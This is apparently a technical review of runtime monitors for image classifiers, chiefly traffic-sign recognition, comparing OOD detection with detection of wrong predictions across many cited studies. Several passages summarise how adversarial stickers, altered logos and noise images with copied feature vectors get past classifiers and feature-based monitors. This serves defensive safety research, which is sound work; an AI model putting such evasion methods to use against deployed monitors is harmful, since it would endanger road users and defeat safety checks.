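1. A monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions from reaching the rest of the system.
2. OOD detection is a substitute for this, based on the belief that a network knows what its training data contain and nothing else.
3. There is no clear test of which inputs are OOD.
4. Classifiers read some OOD inputs correctly, so a perfect OOD monitor would raise false alarms.
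5. Classifiers misread some familiar inputs, so a perfect OOD monitor would miss errors.
6. Researchers can measure directly how many wrong predictions a monitor catches, because they have labelled test images and can run the classifier on them.

They conclude that researchers should judge every monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, including monitors designed as OOD detectors.

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps to show that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is unclear. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. After the first step, the images are visibly different, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly, and nothing in the figures indicates where OOD should begin. It is also unclear whether changing random pixels counts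 as an attack if it causes a few extra errors.

They also cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in pixel space, and infer that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. This evidence is weaker, because a test photograph can come from the same source as the training photographs without lying between any of them.

Others have also found "out-of-distribution" (OOD) hard to define. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the meaning of "distribution" to each application. It also offers a second definition, under which an input is OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, evaluates monitors on how well they detect wrong predictions, partly to avoid this ambiguity.

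Even if everyone agreed on which inputs are OOD, a perfect OOD monitor would still accept a blurred "80" that the classifier reads as "30". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the related argument that in most applications it is unrealistic to assume that only new classes cause failures, so tests should also include input changes that leave the correct label the same.

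### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters, using general images rather than traffic signs. They took existing networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, and combined each test set with nine OOD sets: three with novel classes, three with simulated damage (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with digital attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that separates them perfectly from the test images.

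In the novel-class scenarios, the perfect detector raised no false alarms but caught a median of less than 93% of the wrong predictions. With damaged or attacked images, it caught a smaller share of the wrong predictions and also rejected many correct ones.

These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 80 of 10,000 familiar signs. If the test also includes 10,000 signs from classes it wasn't trained on, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,080 errors, or 99.2%. With only 100 such signs, it catches 100 of 180, or 56%. On roads where unfamiliar signs are rare, a perfect OOD detector could therefore miss a much larger share of the errors than it did in these tests.

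The team also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by OOD images detected. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the classifier gets wrong, so the monitor learns to treat some errors as normal. One of the team's networks misread 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out such images when fitting a range monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

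### Why unfamiliar inputs may still deserve a flag

Suppose snow hides the digits on a speed limit sign and the classifier predicts "50". If the sign is a 50, the prediction is correct, and rejecting it counts as a false alarm. But nothing in the image supports that prediction, and the classifier would probably also predict "50" for an "80" sign under the same snow. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a change in appearance can leave a task without a well-defined answer even though the classes are the same. It recommends labelling such inputs OOD and discarding the predictions.

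Scoring monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions partly accounts for luck, because if the classifier is wrong on most snow-covered speed limit signs, a monitor that accepts them all will miss many errors and score badly. This works only if the test set contains enough of these images, and a rare kind of damage may not appear in it at all.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out-of-model-scope if the network's internal values lack the features that the prediction should rest on, even if the output is correct by luck. The paper studies a network that locates the corners of a runway in images from a landing aircraft, and breaks the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns counted as content if they appeared about equally often in images from four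 different sources, as runway edges did, and as style if they appeared mostly in one or two of the sources, as the textures of a flight simulator did.

About 82% of the network's reliance was on content patterns. A monitor that checked for only 34 of the 512 patterns distinguished images with a runway from images cropped to leave out all four corners, with an AUROC of 96%. Because no correct answer was possible on the cropped images, the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a correct answer reached by luck.

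Damage to an image can also disable a monitor that reads the network's internal values, which is another reason to flag unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues tested two simple monitors on a network that finds runways. Their OOD monitor reads only the image and rejects it if its brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges or entropy (here a measure of how varied the pixel values are) is extreme compared with the training images. Their out-of-model-scope monitor is a range monitor on values from the network's last layer before the output. The percentages below were calculated from their results.

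| Test images | Network's error rate | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Errors caught by out-of-model-scope monitor | Correct predictions rejected by OOD monitor | Correct predictions rejected by out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 27% | 94% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 46% |

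Under heavy noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor missed almost every error. The OOD monitor caught them all by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when the network is wrong on four images out of five. It is much harder to justify in heavy fog, where the OOD monitor rejected nearly all the images even though the network classified 71% of them correctly. The OOD monitor also missed most errors under medium frosted blur.

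On undamaged images, each monitor alone caught about 20% of the errors, and together they caught 35%. This supports using both, since they mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also treats OOD detection and error detection as complementary. However, using both monitors causes more false alarms, and together they rejected 25% of the correct predictions on undamaged images.

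### Snow-covered and foreign signs

The table shows how the definitions apply to six difficult cases, assuming that the training photographs contain nothing similar.

| Case | From the training distribution? | Meant to mislead? | Prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered stop sign, read correctly | No | No | No |
| Foreign version of a known sign | No | No | Depends on the classifier |
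| Sign with randomly placed stickers | No | No | Rarely |
| Sign with an attack that fails | No | Yes | No |
| Logo altered to read as a sign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise image with the features of a sign | No | Yes | Yes |

The snow-covered stop sign is OOD but not out-of-model-scope. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three ways studies treat such images. Some count every changed image of a known class as familiar, some count them all as OOD, and some decide by whether the model classifies the image correctly. A monitor that accepts the stop sign is therefore correct under the first and third conventions and wrong under the second.

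Accepting a stop sign seems sensible even if snow hides part of the word, because the sign's octagonal outline is unique among the GTSRB classes and can identify it. A correct answer therefore doesn't depend on luck, as it would for a speed limit sign with hidden digits.

A foreign version of a known sign, such as a Belgian warning sign with a slightly different pictogram, can be out-of-model-scope for one network but not for another, even if both were trained on the same German photographs. It is out-of-model-scope only for the network that misclassifies it.

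Existing detectors have trouble rejecting new classes without also rejecting such signs. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on general photographs, setting each threshold to reject 75% of images from new classes. All seven rejected correctly classified images significantly more often when those images had an altered appearance. If sign detectors behave the same way, a car that crosses a border could get many false alarms on signs it classifies correctly.

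Some foreign signs look like domestic ones but have a different meaning. A British "30" sign looks almost the same as a German one but means 30 miles per hour, or about 48 km/h. A classifier that reads it as 30 km/h is wrong, but the image may contain nothing that a monitor would flag. Catching the error would require information about which country the car is in.

### Stickers and failed attacks

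Stickers on road signs are usually put there by vandals who aren't thinking about classifiers. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 networks on GTSRB and tested them on five kinds of sign with pictures of ordinary stickers added. They matched each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering about 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy.

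Most signs with random stickers are therefore neither in-distribution errors nor adversarial inputs, because both labels require an error. Whether they count as OOD depends on the training set. GTSRB includes some signs with graffiti, so a sign with one small sticker may not be very unusual.

The result was very different when the team searched for the sticker positions that caused the most errors. They put stickers on real signs and filmed them from a moving car. They also tested an adversarial patch, a printed pattern from earlier research meant to mislead a network wherever it appears on an object. For each sign, the table shows the average accuracy of the two or three networks tested on it.

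| Sign | No stickers | Stickers in chosen positions | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85% | 0.71% | 100% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.59% | 99.37% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 5.15% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 99.37% |

The chosen stickers covered about 18% of the sign, slightly less than the largest random coverage, so position mattered more than area. On the "30" sign, only the "3" distinguishes it from a 20 or an 80. The stickers never caused an error on the stop sign, which can be recognised by both its word and its shape.

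These altered signs may not all count as adversarial inputs, because a person must still be able to see the original content of an adversarial input. If a sticker covers the whole "3", a human driver can't read the limit either. Bayzidi and colleagues don't report whether people could still read the signs. They suggest that a prediction of "30" should require a visible "3". Valentin and colleagues similarly check for the features behind a prediction.

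A randomly placed sticker could also cover the "3". The image would then be the same as if an attacker had chosen that position, so no detector could distinguish the two cases using only the image. Detectors of adversarial inputs can recognise typical traces of an attack but can't establish intent.

The adversarial patch is an example of a failed attack. It covered about 24% of the sign, more than the successful stickers, but left the important features visible, and the networks remained at least 99% accurate. By definition, the images they classified correctly aren't adversarial inputs, even though someone had altered the signs to mislead a classifier. They are OOD if the training set contains no such patches.

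A monitor judged on how well it catches wrong predictions should accept these images. A security team might want to know about them anyway, because the same patch could work on another network or after a software update. Failed attacks are common in research. One of Gasimov's networks still classified about 45% of the FGSM images correctly, and a perfect attack detector would reject all of those correct predictions.

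### Logos and blank signs that read as traffic signs

An attacker can also start with something that isn't a traffic sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank coloured signs so that a GTSRB model classified them as a traffic sign of the attacker's choice. They call this an "out-of-distribution attack".

The recognition system ignores low-confidence predictions, which normally protects it from logos. Unaltered logos got low confidence, and their labels changed with small changes in the view. Unaltered blank signs got high confidence, but their labels also changed with the angle and the light, so checking whether the label stays the same across frames could reject them. Altered versions of both kept their labels with high confidence as conditions varied, so they could pass both checks.

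The team chose two examples of each kind that had worked well in simulation, printed them as posters and drove past them at about 16 km/h. The drive-by figures below give the share of frames in which the system assigned the attacker's chosen label, out of the frames in which it found a sign. The last column comes from digital tests on a classifier after adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set.

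| Starting image | Attack success in drive-by tests | Attack success after adversarial training (digital) |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | 52.50% | 11.42% |
| Blank sign | 96.51% | 6.67% |
| Real traffic sign | 92.82% | 2.53% |

Adversarial training helped against altered logos, blank signs and real signs, but the classifier remained more vulnerable to the first two. About 16 of 140 altered logos still fooled it, compared with about 11 of 440 altered real signs, though these numbers are small. The difference may arise because the attacked images in its training set were all made from traffic signs.

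A logo altered by an attacker is clearly an OOD input, and it is adversarial in the everyday sense. It doesn't meet the formal definition of an adversarial input, which requires the classifier to have labeled the original correctly. No sign class is correct for a logo, so the classifier was already wrong about the original. The attacker made an unstable, low-confidence error stable and confident, mainly helping the logo get past the checks that would have rejected it.

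The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* distinguishes attacks on familiar signs, which target the classifier, from attacks on unfamiliar inputs, which can target the OOD detector. A monitor can therefore be good at rejecting ordinary logos and altered traffic signs but still accept an altered logo.

### Noise images with the features of real signs

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020; not the ODIN team) produced an even more extreme case in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*. They created 12,630 images that look like random noise, one for each image in the GTSRB test set. The classifier was over 99% accurate on real signs and represented each image by a feature vector of 128 numbers. For most of the noise images, the feature vector differed from that of the matching real sign by an average of less than 0.1% of the largest value in the real sign's vector.

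Any detector that uses only this feature vector will therefore give a noise image almost the same score as the matching real sign, as long as its score changes smoothly with the features. This applies to Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances when they use this layer, and to confidence and energy, because the classifier computes its logits from the same vector. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a detector that rejects the noise images will also reject the real signs.

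Many images must share a feature vector because there are far more possible images than vectors. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. If each feature takes 32 bits, the vector has only 4,096 bits, so there are on average 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ possible images for every possible vector. The experiment shows that some noise images share a vector with a real sign and can be found, although the count alone doesn't prove that any exist.

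These images don't fit the definition of an adversarial input either, because they contain no sign for a person to recognise. Liang, Ma and colleagues say their attack is completely different from an adversarial attack. It also differs from the attack in *DARTS*, despite the similar name, because Sitawarin and colleagues targeted a particular label rather than the features of a particular sign. A faulty camera is very unlikely to produce such an image by chance, so the result mainly shows how a feature-based monitor can fail against a deliberate attacker.

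Familiar and unfamiliar images can also have similar features without an attacker. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of just 53.7%, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. For the same reason, a detector could miss an unfamiliar "40" sign.

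Li and colleagues estimated how well any feature-based detector could do by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, which gave it information a real detector wouldn't have. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult test, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. A more complex classifier might do better, so this is only an estimate of the limit.

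A monitor that reads the image itself can use information that the feature vector has lost. Liang, Ma and colleagues could not defeat one detector that models the input image directly. They argue that an autoencoder should also catch their noise images, though they had not tested this. If its internal features for a noise image match those of a stop sign, it will rebuild a stop sign, which looks nothing like the noise. Monitors that read the image can still be defeated. On photographs of faces, Liang, Ma and colleagues defeated a normalizing flow, the type of model that Gasimov used to detect attacks on traffic signs.

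## How well one detector catches all three types

Researchers have not yet shown that one trained detector can reliably catch all three types of failure. In a 2021 comparison on traffic signs, three monitors performed close to chance in most tests, partly because of how the researchers set the thresholds. Later detectors trained on examples of failures do better on general photographs, but they are less accurate on kinds of failure missing from their training. The classifier's own confidence score is still hard to beat on familiar images, but it often fails to detect attacks.

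### Three monitors on 79 test sets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compares three monitors, one for each place a monitor can get its data. ALOOC uses the image itself. It learns to rebuild the training images of each class and rejects an image that it rebuilds badly. Outside-the-Box reduces the values of a hidden layer to two numbers and rejects an image if its numbers fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. ODIN uses the classifier's output.

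The classifier was a LeNet, a simple early design, with about 100,000 parameters. The team trained one version on GTSRB and another on CIFAR-10. Each of the 79 test sets mixed familiar images with one kind of unfamiliar image. Three used images from novel classes, and the others used familiar images altered with, for example, snow, fog, noise, rotation or an FGSM attack.

The team scored the monitors in two ways. The first asks whether the monitor detected the OOD images, and the second asks whether it stopped wrong predictions. The two scores differ in four cases:

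| Image | Prediction | Monitor | Score for OOD detection | Score for avoiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Wrong | Rejects | False alarm | Detection |
| Familiar | Wrong | Accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed detection |
| Altered, known class | Right | Rejects | Detection | False alarm |
| Altered, known class | Right | Accepts | Missed detection | Correct acceptance |

For novel classes the two scores always agree, because every prediction is wrong.

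The next table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for OOD detection with the GTSRB classifier. A value near 0 means the detector does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Unfamiliar images | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| FGSM attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
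| Rotated signs | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only one of these 18 results is good, which is ALOOC's detection of heavy snow. In heavy fog, ALOOC did worse than guessing. A possible reason is that snow adds detail that the monitor can't rebuild, while fog leaves a smoother image that is easier to rebuild. No monitor did well on Belgian signs or on photographs of animals and vehicles, though the photographs should be much easier to detect. Across all 79 test sets, the team found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors.

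The monitors also worsened results on familiar signs, so a car that meets mostly such signs would have done better without any of them. On familiar GTSRB images, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, which fell to 0.51 with ALOOC, 0.64 with Outside-the-Box and 0.50 with ODIN. On CIFAR-10, the MCC fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64.

### How much the thresholds explain

Ferreira and colleagues set every threshold using only familiar images, which is realistic, but their choices were crude. For ALOOC, they used each class's average rebuilding error as the threshold. Many normal images have errors above their class average, so this threshold is bound to produce false alarms.

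ODIN's threshold was the lowest score of any training image, so it should accept almost every familiar sign. Yet its published false alarm rate in the Belgian test is 99%. ALOOC's rates are also hard to explain. Its false alarm rate on familiar signs is 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, although the familiar signs should be the same in both. Its detection rate is 71% in both, although snow and fog look very different. Unless the settings changed between tests, these are the rates we would expect if familiar images were counted as the "positive" cases. The MCC is the same whichever images are counted as positive, so it is the safer figure to use.

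The small classifier also affects the results, because two of the three monitors use its internal values or its output. In Kirchheim and Ortmeier's later tests on GTSRB, confidence alone detected far OOD images almost perfectly. So the scores can be informative with another network, even if a badly chosen threshold makes the monitor useless. The 2021 study reports no AUROC, so its results don't show whether the scores or the thresholds were poor. Its most reliable finding is that a monitor tuned only on familiar images can easily do more harm than good.

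Engineers can tune a monitor on OOD images to catch one kind very accurately, but this changes how well it catches other kinds. *Monitizer* (2024) describes a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, and tests it on a network for handwritten digits. The monitor that was best at detecting random noise was the worst at detecting digits with inverted colours.

### OOD detectors under attack

An attacker can also alter familiar signs so that an OOD detector treats them as unfamiliar. *HALO* (2025) tested this with GTSRB as the familiar data and photographs of textures as the OOD data. The attack changed the signs by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The table gives the AUROC for telling signs from textures.

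| Training method | No attack | Signs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.76% | 4.75% |
| TRADES | 93.79% | 82.74% |
| ALOE | 91.50% | 77.61% |
| ATD | 97.93% | 92.23% |
| HALO | 99.75% | 98.32% |

Outlier exposure was excellent without an attack. Under attack, it scored an altered sign as more suspicious than a texture in about 95% of pairs. The other four methods are designed to resist attacks, and all did much better under them. Of the five methods, all except ATD used plain confidence as the score, so the large differences among those four come from how the researchers trained the networks.

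This kind of attack makes the monitor reject good signs rather than making the classifier misread them. Textures are also far OOD inputs, so the results don't show whether HALO could recognise an unfamiliar "40" sign under attack.

### One linear detector for four kinds of bad input

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) tried to detect all three types with a single linear support vector machine, which multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight and adds up the results. It is given the classifier's feature vector and the class probabilities, with the probabilities sorted from highest to lowest. For the CIFAR-10 network, that makes 2,048 + 10 = 2,058 numbers.

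The four kinds of bad input were misclassified familiar images, damaged images, images from other datasets, and attacked images. Damaged and attacked images counted as bad only if the classifier got them wrong. The good inputs were familiar images that it got right. Each test used equal numbers of good and bad inputs. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10. Every row except the last uses a separate detector, trained on that row's kind of bad input.

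| Bad inputs | Confidence | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Images of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Damaged images | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| FGSM attack | 83.0% | 98.0% |
| PGD attack | 99.9% | 100% |
| All kinds together | 92.5% | 96.9% |

The linear detector helped least with ordinary errors. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 84.7% on these errors, slightly below confidence at 86.0%, and 93.1% on all kinds together. The paper's headline figures are higher, 97.3% for CIFAR-10 and 95.7% for Tiny ImageNet, but they require a classifier trained with outlier exposure.

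The joint detector's one clear gap was PGD. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, PGD images had an average confidence of nearly 100%, compared with 86% and 80% for correctly classified images. All other bad inputs tended to have lower confidence. A detector trained to reject low-confidence inputs will therefore tend to accept PGD images. The 99.9% for confidence in the PGD row was probably obtained by treating unusually high confidence as the sign of a bad input. A monitor with a single confidence threshold can't reject both unusually low and unusually high confidence, and Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD needs its own detector.

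They also trained the detector on three kinds of failure and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. The AUROC fell from 99.9% to 82.2% for FGSM and from 99.8% to 95.2% for damaged images. The house numbers used as OOD images were still easy to detect, with an AUROC of 98.7%. For misclassified familiar images, the AUROC was 86.3%, below the 93.0% that confidence achieves without training. The detector had apparently learned the features of particular failures more than any general sign of a wrong prediction.

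Its best result is for bad inputs with a confidence above 99.999%, excluding PGD. Detecting these by their confidence was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 51.3%, while the linear detector reached 92.2%. The feature vector therefore contains useful information that is missing from the confidence. But the test pooled several kinds of failure, so it is unclear how many confident errors on familiar images the detector would catch.

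Such a detector would have few ordinary errors to learn from if it were trained on a sign classifier. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 475 test images, whereas a classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies only about 126 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images. Gorbett and Blanchard also expect an attack aimed at the feature vector to defeat their detector. Liang, Ma and colleagues showed on a GTSRB network that an attacker can make a noise image whose feature vector almost exactly matches that of a real sign.

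### A detector that measures gradients

Lust and Condurache (2021), in *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples*, measured how much a training step would change the classifier if its own prediction were the correct label. Their detector, GraN, works in five steps:

1. The classifier predicts a class for the original image.
2. GraN blurs the image slightly, and the classifier processes the blurred copy.
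3. GraN computes the loss for the blurred copy, using the class from step 1 as the label. It then computes the gradient of the loss for every weight in the network, as in training, but leaves the weights unchanged.
4. It adds up the absolute gradients in each layer, which gives one number per layer.
5. A logistic regression, a formula with one learned weight per layer, turns these numbers into a probability that the prediction is wrong.

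For the weights of the last layer, the sum in step 4 is

G = 2 × (1 − q) × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z₁₂₈|)

where q is the probability that the blurred copy gives to the original prediction, and z is the feature vector of the blurred copy. Take the earlier example of a clean 30 sign that still gets 95% for "30" after blurring. The first part of the formula, 2 × (1 − q), is 0.10. The attacked version first gets the label "80", but the blurred copy gives "80" only 30%, so this part is 1.40. If the feature vectors are about the same size, the gradient is 14 times as large for the attacked sign.

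The formula also shows that GraN is likely to miss errors where the classifier stays confident after blurring. Suppose an 80 sign is so smeared that the classifier predicts "30", and still gives "30" a probability of 98% after blurring. The first part is then only 0.04, lower than for the clean sign. The gradients in earlier layers are computed from the same difference at the output, so they tend to be small too.

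Lust and Condurache tested two network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last column shows the other detector in each comparison.

| Task | GraN | Mahalanobis distance | Other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of attack | 94.1% | 93.8% | 89.7% (distance to nearest neighbours) |
| Images from other datasets | 98.7% | 98.4% | 92.4% (ODIN) |
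| Errors on unaltered and noisy images | 89.2% | 73.4% | 76.1% (change in confidence after blurring) |

The third task is the most informative about errors. To make the noisy images, the researchers added noise until the classifier got half of them wrong. The detector then had to separate the misclassified noisy images from the correctly classified ones, so detecting the noise alone wasn't enough.

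The Mahalanobis distance was poor at detecting errors on unaltered images. With one network design, its AUROC was 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on CIFAR-100, close to guessing. Lust and Condurache explain that images on the border between two classes are close to correctly classified images, so their distance is small. GraN instead measures how strongly the network's values conflict with the predicted class.

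These averages cover many detectors, each trained separately with the same method. For each attack, dataset and kind of noise, the researchers trained the logistic regression on examples of that failure and chose the amount of blur to suit it. A car can't know in advance which failure it will meet, so it would need one set of weights for all of them. The researchers list removing the need for such examples as future work.

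GraN suits small computers because it stores at most a few hundred parameters, compared with 158,000 to 455,000 for the Mahalanobis detector. On a desktop graphics processor, it added 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per image, mostly to compute the gradients.

### Why stability helps against attacks but not with ordinary errors

GraN combines a check on the output with a check on whether the prediction stays the same when the image is blurred. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined the second kind of check on its own. They applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is high if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence barely changes.

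Across 201 evaluations on general and medical images, consistency was worse than confidence at detecting errors on unaltered images for every family of networks. For one large group of networks, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. But under PGD attacks that changed pixel values by up to 2 of 255 steps, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 83%. Confidence had an AUROC of only 37% because it was usually higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

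A short proof explains the first result. A change to the image can alter the predicted class only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two highest logits of the original image, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector of changes in all the logits. If the gap is 5, the logits must move by at least 3.5. If it is 0.8, a movement of 0.6 can be enough. The predictions that change are therefore mostly those with a small gap, which confidence already marks as doubtful.

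Stability could still help if the logits of wrong predictions moved more than those of right predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh measured this and found almost no difference, with an AUROC of 51.5%. Attacks are an exception because they can produce a wrong prediction that has a large gap but still changes when the input is mildly altered.

Consistency also helped on photographs with added noise, but not on those with other kinds of damage. An adaptive attacker can evade the check by searching for stable errors, although far fewer of the attacks then succeed.

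Combining scores can protect against some of these weaknesses. CANARY, Shin and Kim's detector that adds a feature distance to confidence, did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with damaged or unusual images, and it never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.02 percentage points. Those tests included no deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the combination would catch adversarial inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence.

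### A second network that learns from attacks

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained a separate network, the "mentor", to predict from the image alone whether a classifier would classify it correctly. During training, the mentor also learns to reproduce the classifier's probabilities.

The researchers first compared mentors trained on familiar, damaged and attacked images. Each training set included both right and wrong predictions by the classifier. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mentors trained on attacked images were the best at predicting errors across all three types. According to Han and Zhang, this is because slightly attacked images lie close to the classifier's decision boundaries, so the mentor learns where predictions change.

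The size of the attacks used in training strongly affected the mentors' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, mentors trained on attacks that changed pixel values by up to 1 of 255 steps had an average accuracy of 74.3%. With changes of up to 8 steps, the average fell to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Training on every type of failure in the test gave 78.4%, only 4.1 percentage points more than training on the 1-step attacks.

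The final version, SuperMentor, is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small patches. Han and Zhang trained it on one kind of mild attack and tested it on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. Their score averages the share of correct predictions it accepts and the share of wrong predictions it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The averages for each type and the last column are calculated from their published results.

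| Predictor | Familiar images | Damaged images | Attacked images | Published average | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 73.3% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Best other trained predictor | 68.6% | 68.4% | 64.8% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Confidence limit of 0.7 | 77.5% | 73.2% | 56.1% | 65.1% | 68.9% |

SuperMentor has the best average accuracy, but only because it is much better on attacks. A simple confidence threshold was more accurate on both familiar and damaged images. With the threshold set at 0.9, its accuracy on familiar images was 78.7%.

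The published average also gives attacks a lot of weight, because 12 of its 25 test sets contain attacked images, 12 contain damaged images and only one contains unaltered familiar images. Weighting the three types equally cuts SuperMentor's lead over the confidence limit from 5.3 to 2.4 percentage points. On roads where attacks are rare, the confidence limit could well be the better choice.

The OOD images in this comparison all showed known classes, degraded mildly to severely by noise, blur, spatter or strong colours. In further tests, SuperMentor scored 70% to 71% on objects with swapped backgrounds, but only about 62% on drawings and other artistic versions of known objects. The study used no traffic signs, so it provides no direct evidence about an unfamiliar "40" sign.

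Even 70% accuracy would be far too low for a car. Suppose a sign classifier makes 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the mentor correctly identifies 70% of the errors and 70% of the correct predictions. The mentor would catch 70 errors but reject 2,970 correct predictions.

The training method could still be useful for signs. Scholz and colleagues had too few errors on GTSRB to train their loss-based monitor well, and mild attacks could supply thousands more. However, the tests attacked only the classifier. Han and Zhang argue that the mentor has different weaknesses, but an adaptive attacker could look for a change that misleads both it and the classifier.

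*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes another monitor, a network that learns from the classifier's internal values instead of the image. It follows these values from layer to layer and trains on both shifted and attacked images. Its average AUROC was 79.0%, but this average is unreliable because the standard deviation over three training runs was 25.3 points. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, at least one run must have scored about 51% or lower.

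### What each family of detectors catches

The table shows results for the main families of detectors. Results marked with an asterisk come from general images, including pictures of runways, and the rest come from traffic signs. The last column lists harmless images that each family is likely to flag as failures.

| Detector family | In-distribution errors | OOD inputs | Adversarial inputs | Likely false alarms |
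|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Catches most, misses confident errors | Catches far images, misses some objects that resemble signs | Misses many strong attacks, which can raise confidence | Blurred signs read correctly |
| Energy and ODIN | No better than confidence* | Energy catches far images, ODIN failed with a fixed threshold | ODIN was weak against FGSM | Known classes with a changed appearance* |
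| Distance between feature vectors | Weak, because misread images can be close to a known class* | Catches far images, can miss new classes with familiar features* | Catches known attacks, misses images that copy a sign's features | Rare versions of a known sign |
| Activation ranges | Weak, because values can stay within their range* | Slightly better than guessing on Belgian signs, no better in snow | No better than guessing on FGSM | New signs from rare classes |
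| Models of the image | Weak, because a normal image can still be misread* | Caught heavy snow, failed in heavy fog | Normalizing flows catch known attacks, autoencoders are weak | Unusual images that are still readable |
| Stability under small changes | Worse than confidence* | Helps with noise but not with other damage* | Catches small digital changes*, may miss stickers | Small or faded signs |
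| Gradients | Catches unstable errors*, likely to miss stable ones | Catches images from other datasets* | Catches attacks it has trained on* | Ambiguous signs read correctly |
| Trained error predictors | Many more false alarms than confidence for about as many errors caught | Catch kinds they have trained on* | Catch attacks like those in training* | Rare sign classes |

The table doesn't support a precise ranking of the detectors, because the studies used different networks, thresholds and definitions of failure. It also contains little evidence on stickers or on unfamiliar signs that closely resemble known ones, although both matter in real driving.

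Schotschneider and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2025 survey, but grouped monitors only by where they read. They used ticks to show how well the existing methods cover each type of failure:

| Where the monitor reads | Generalization errors | OOD errors | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Internal values | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Output | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

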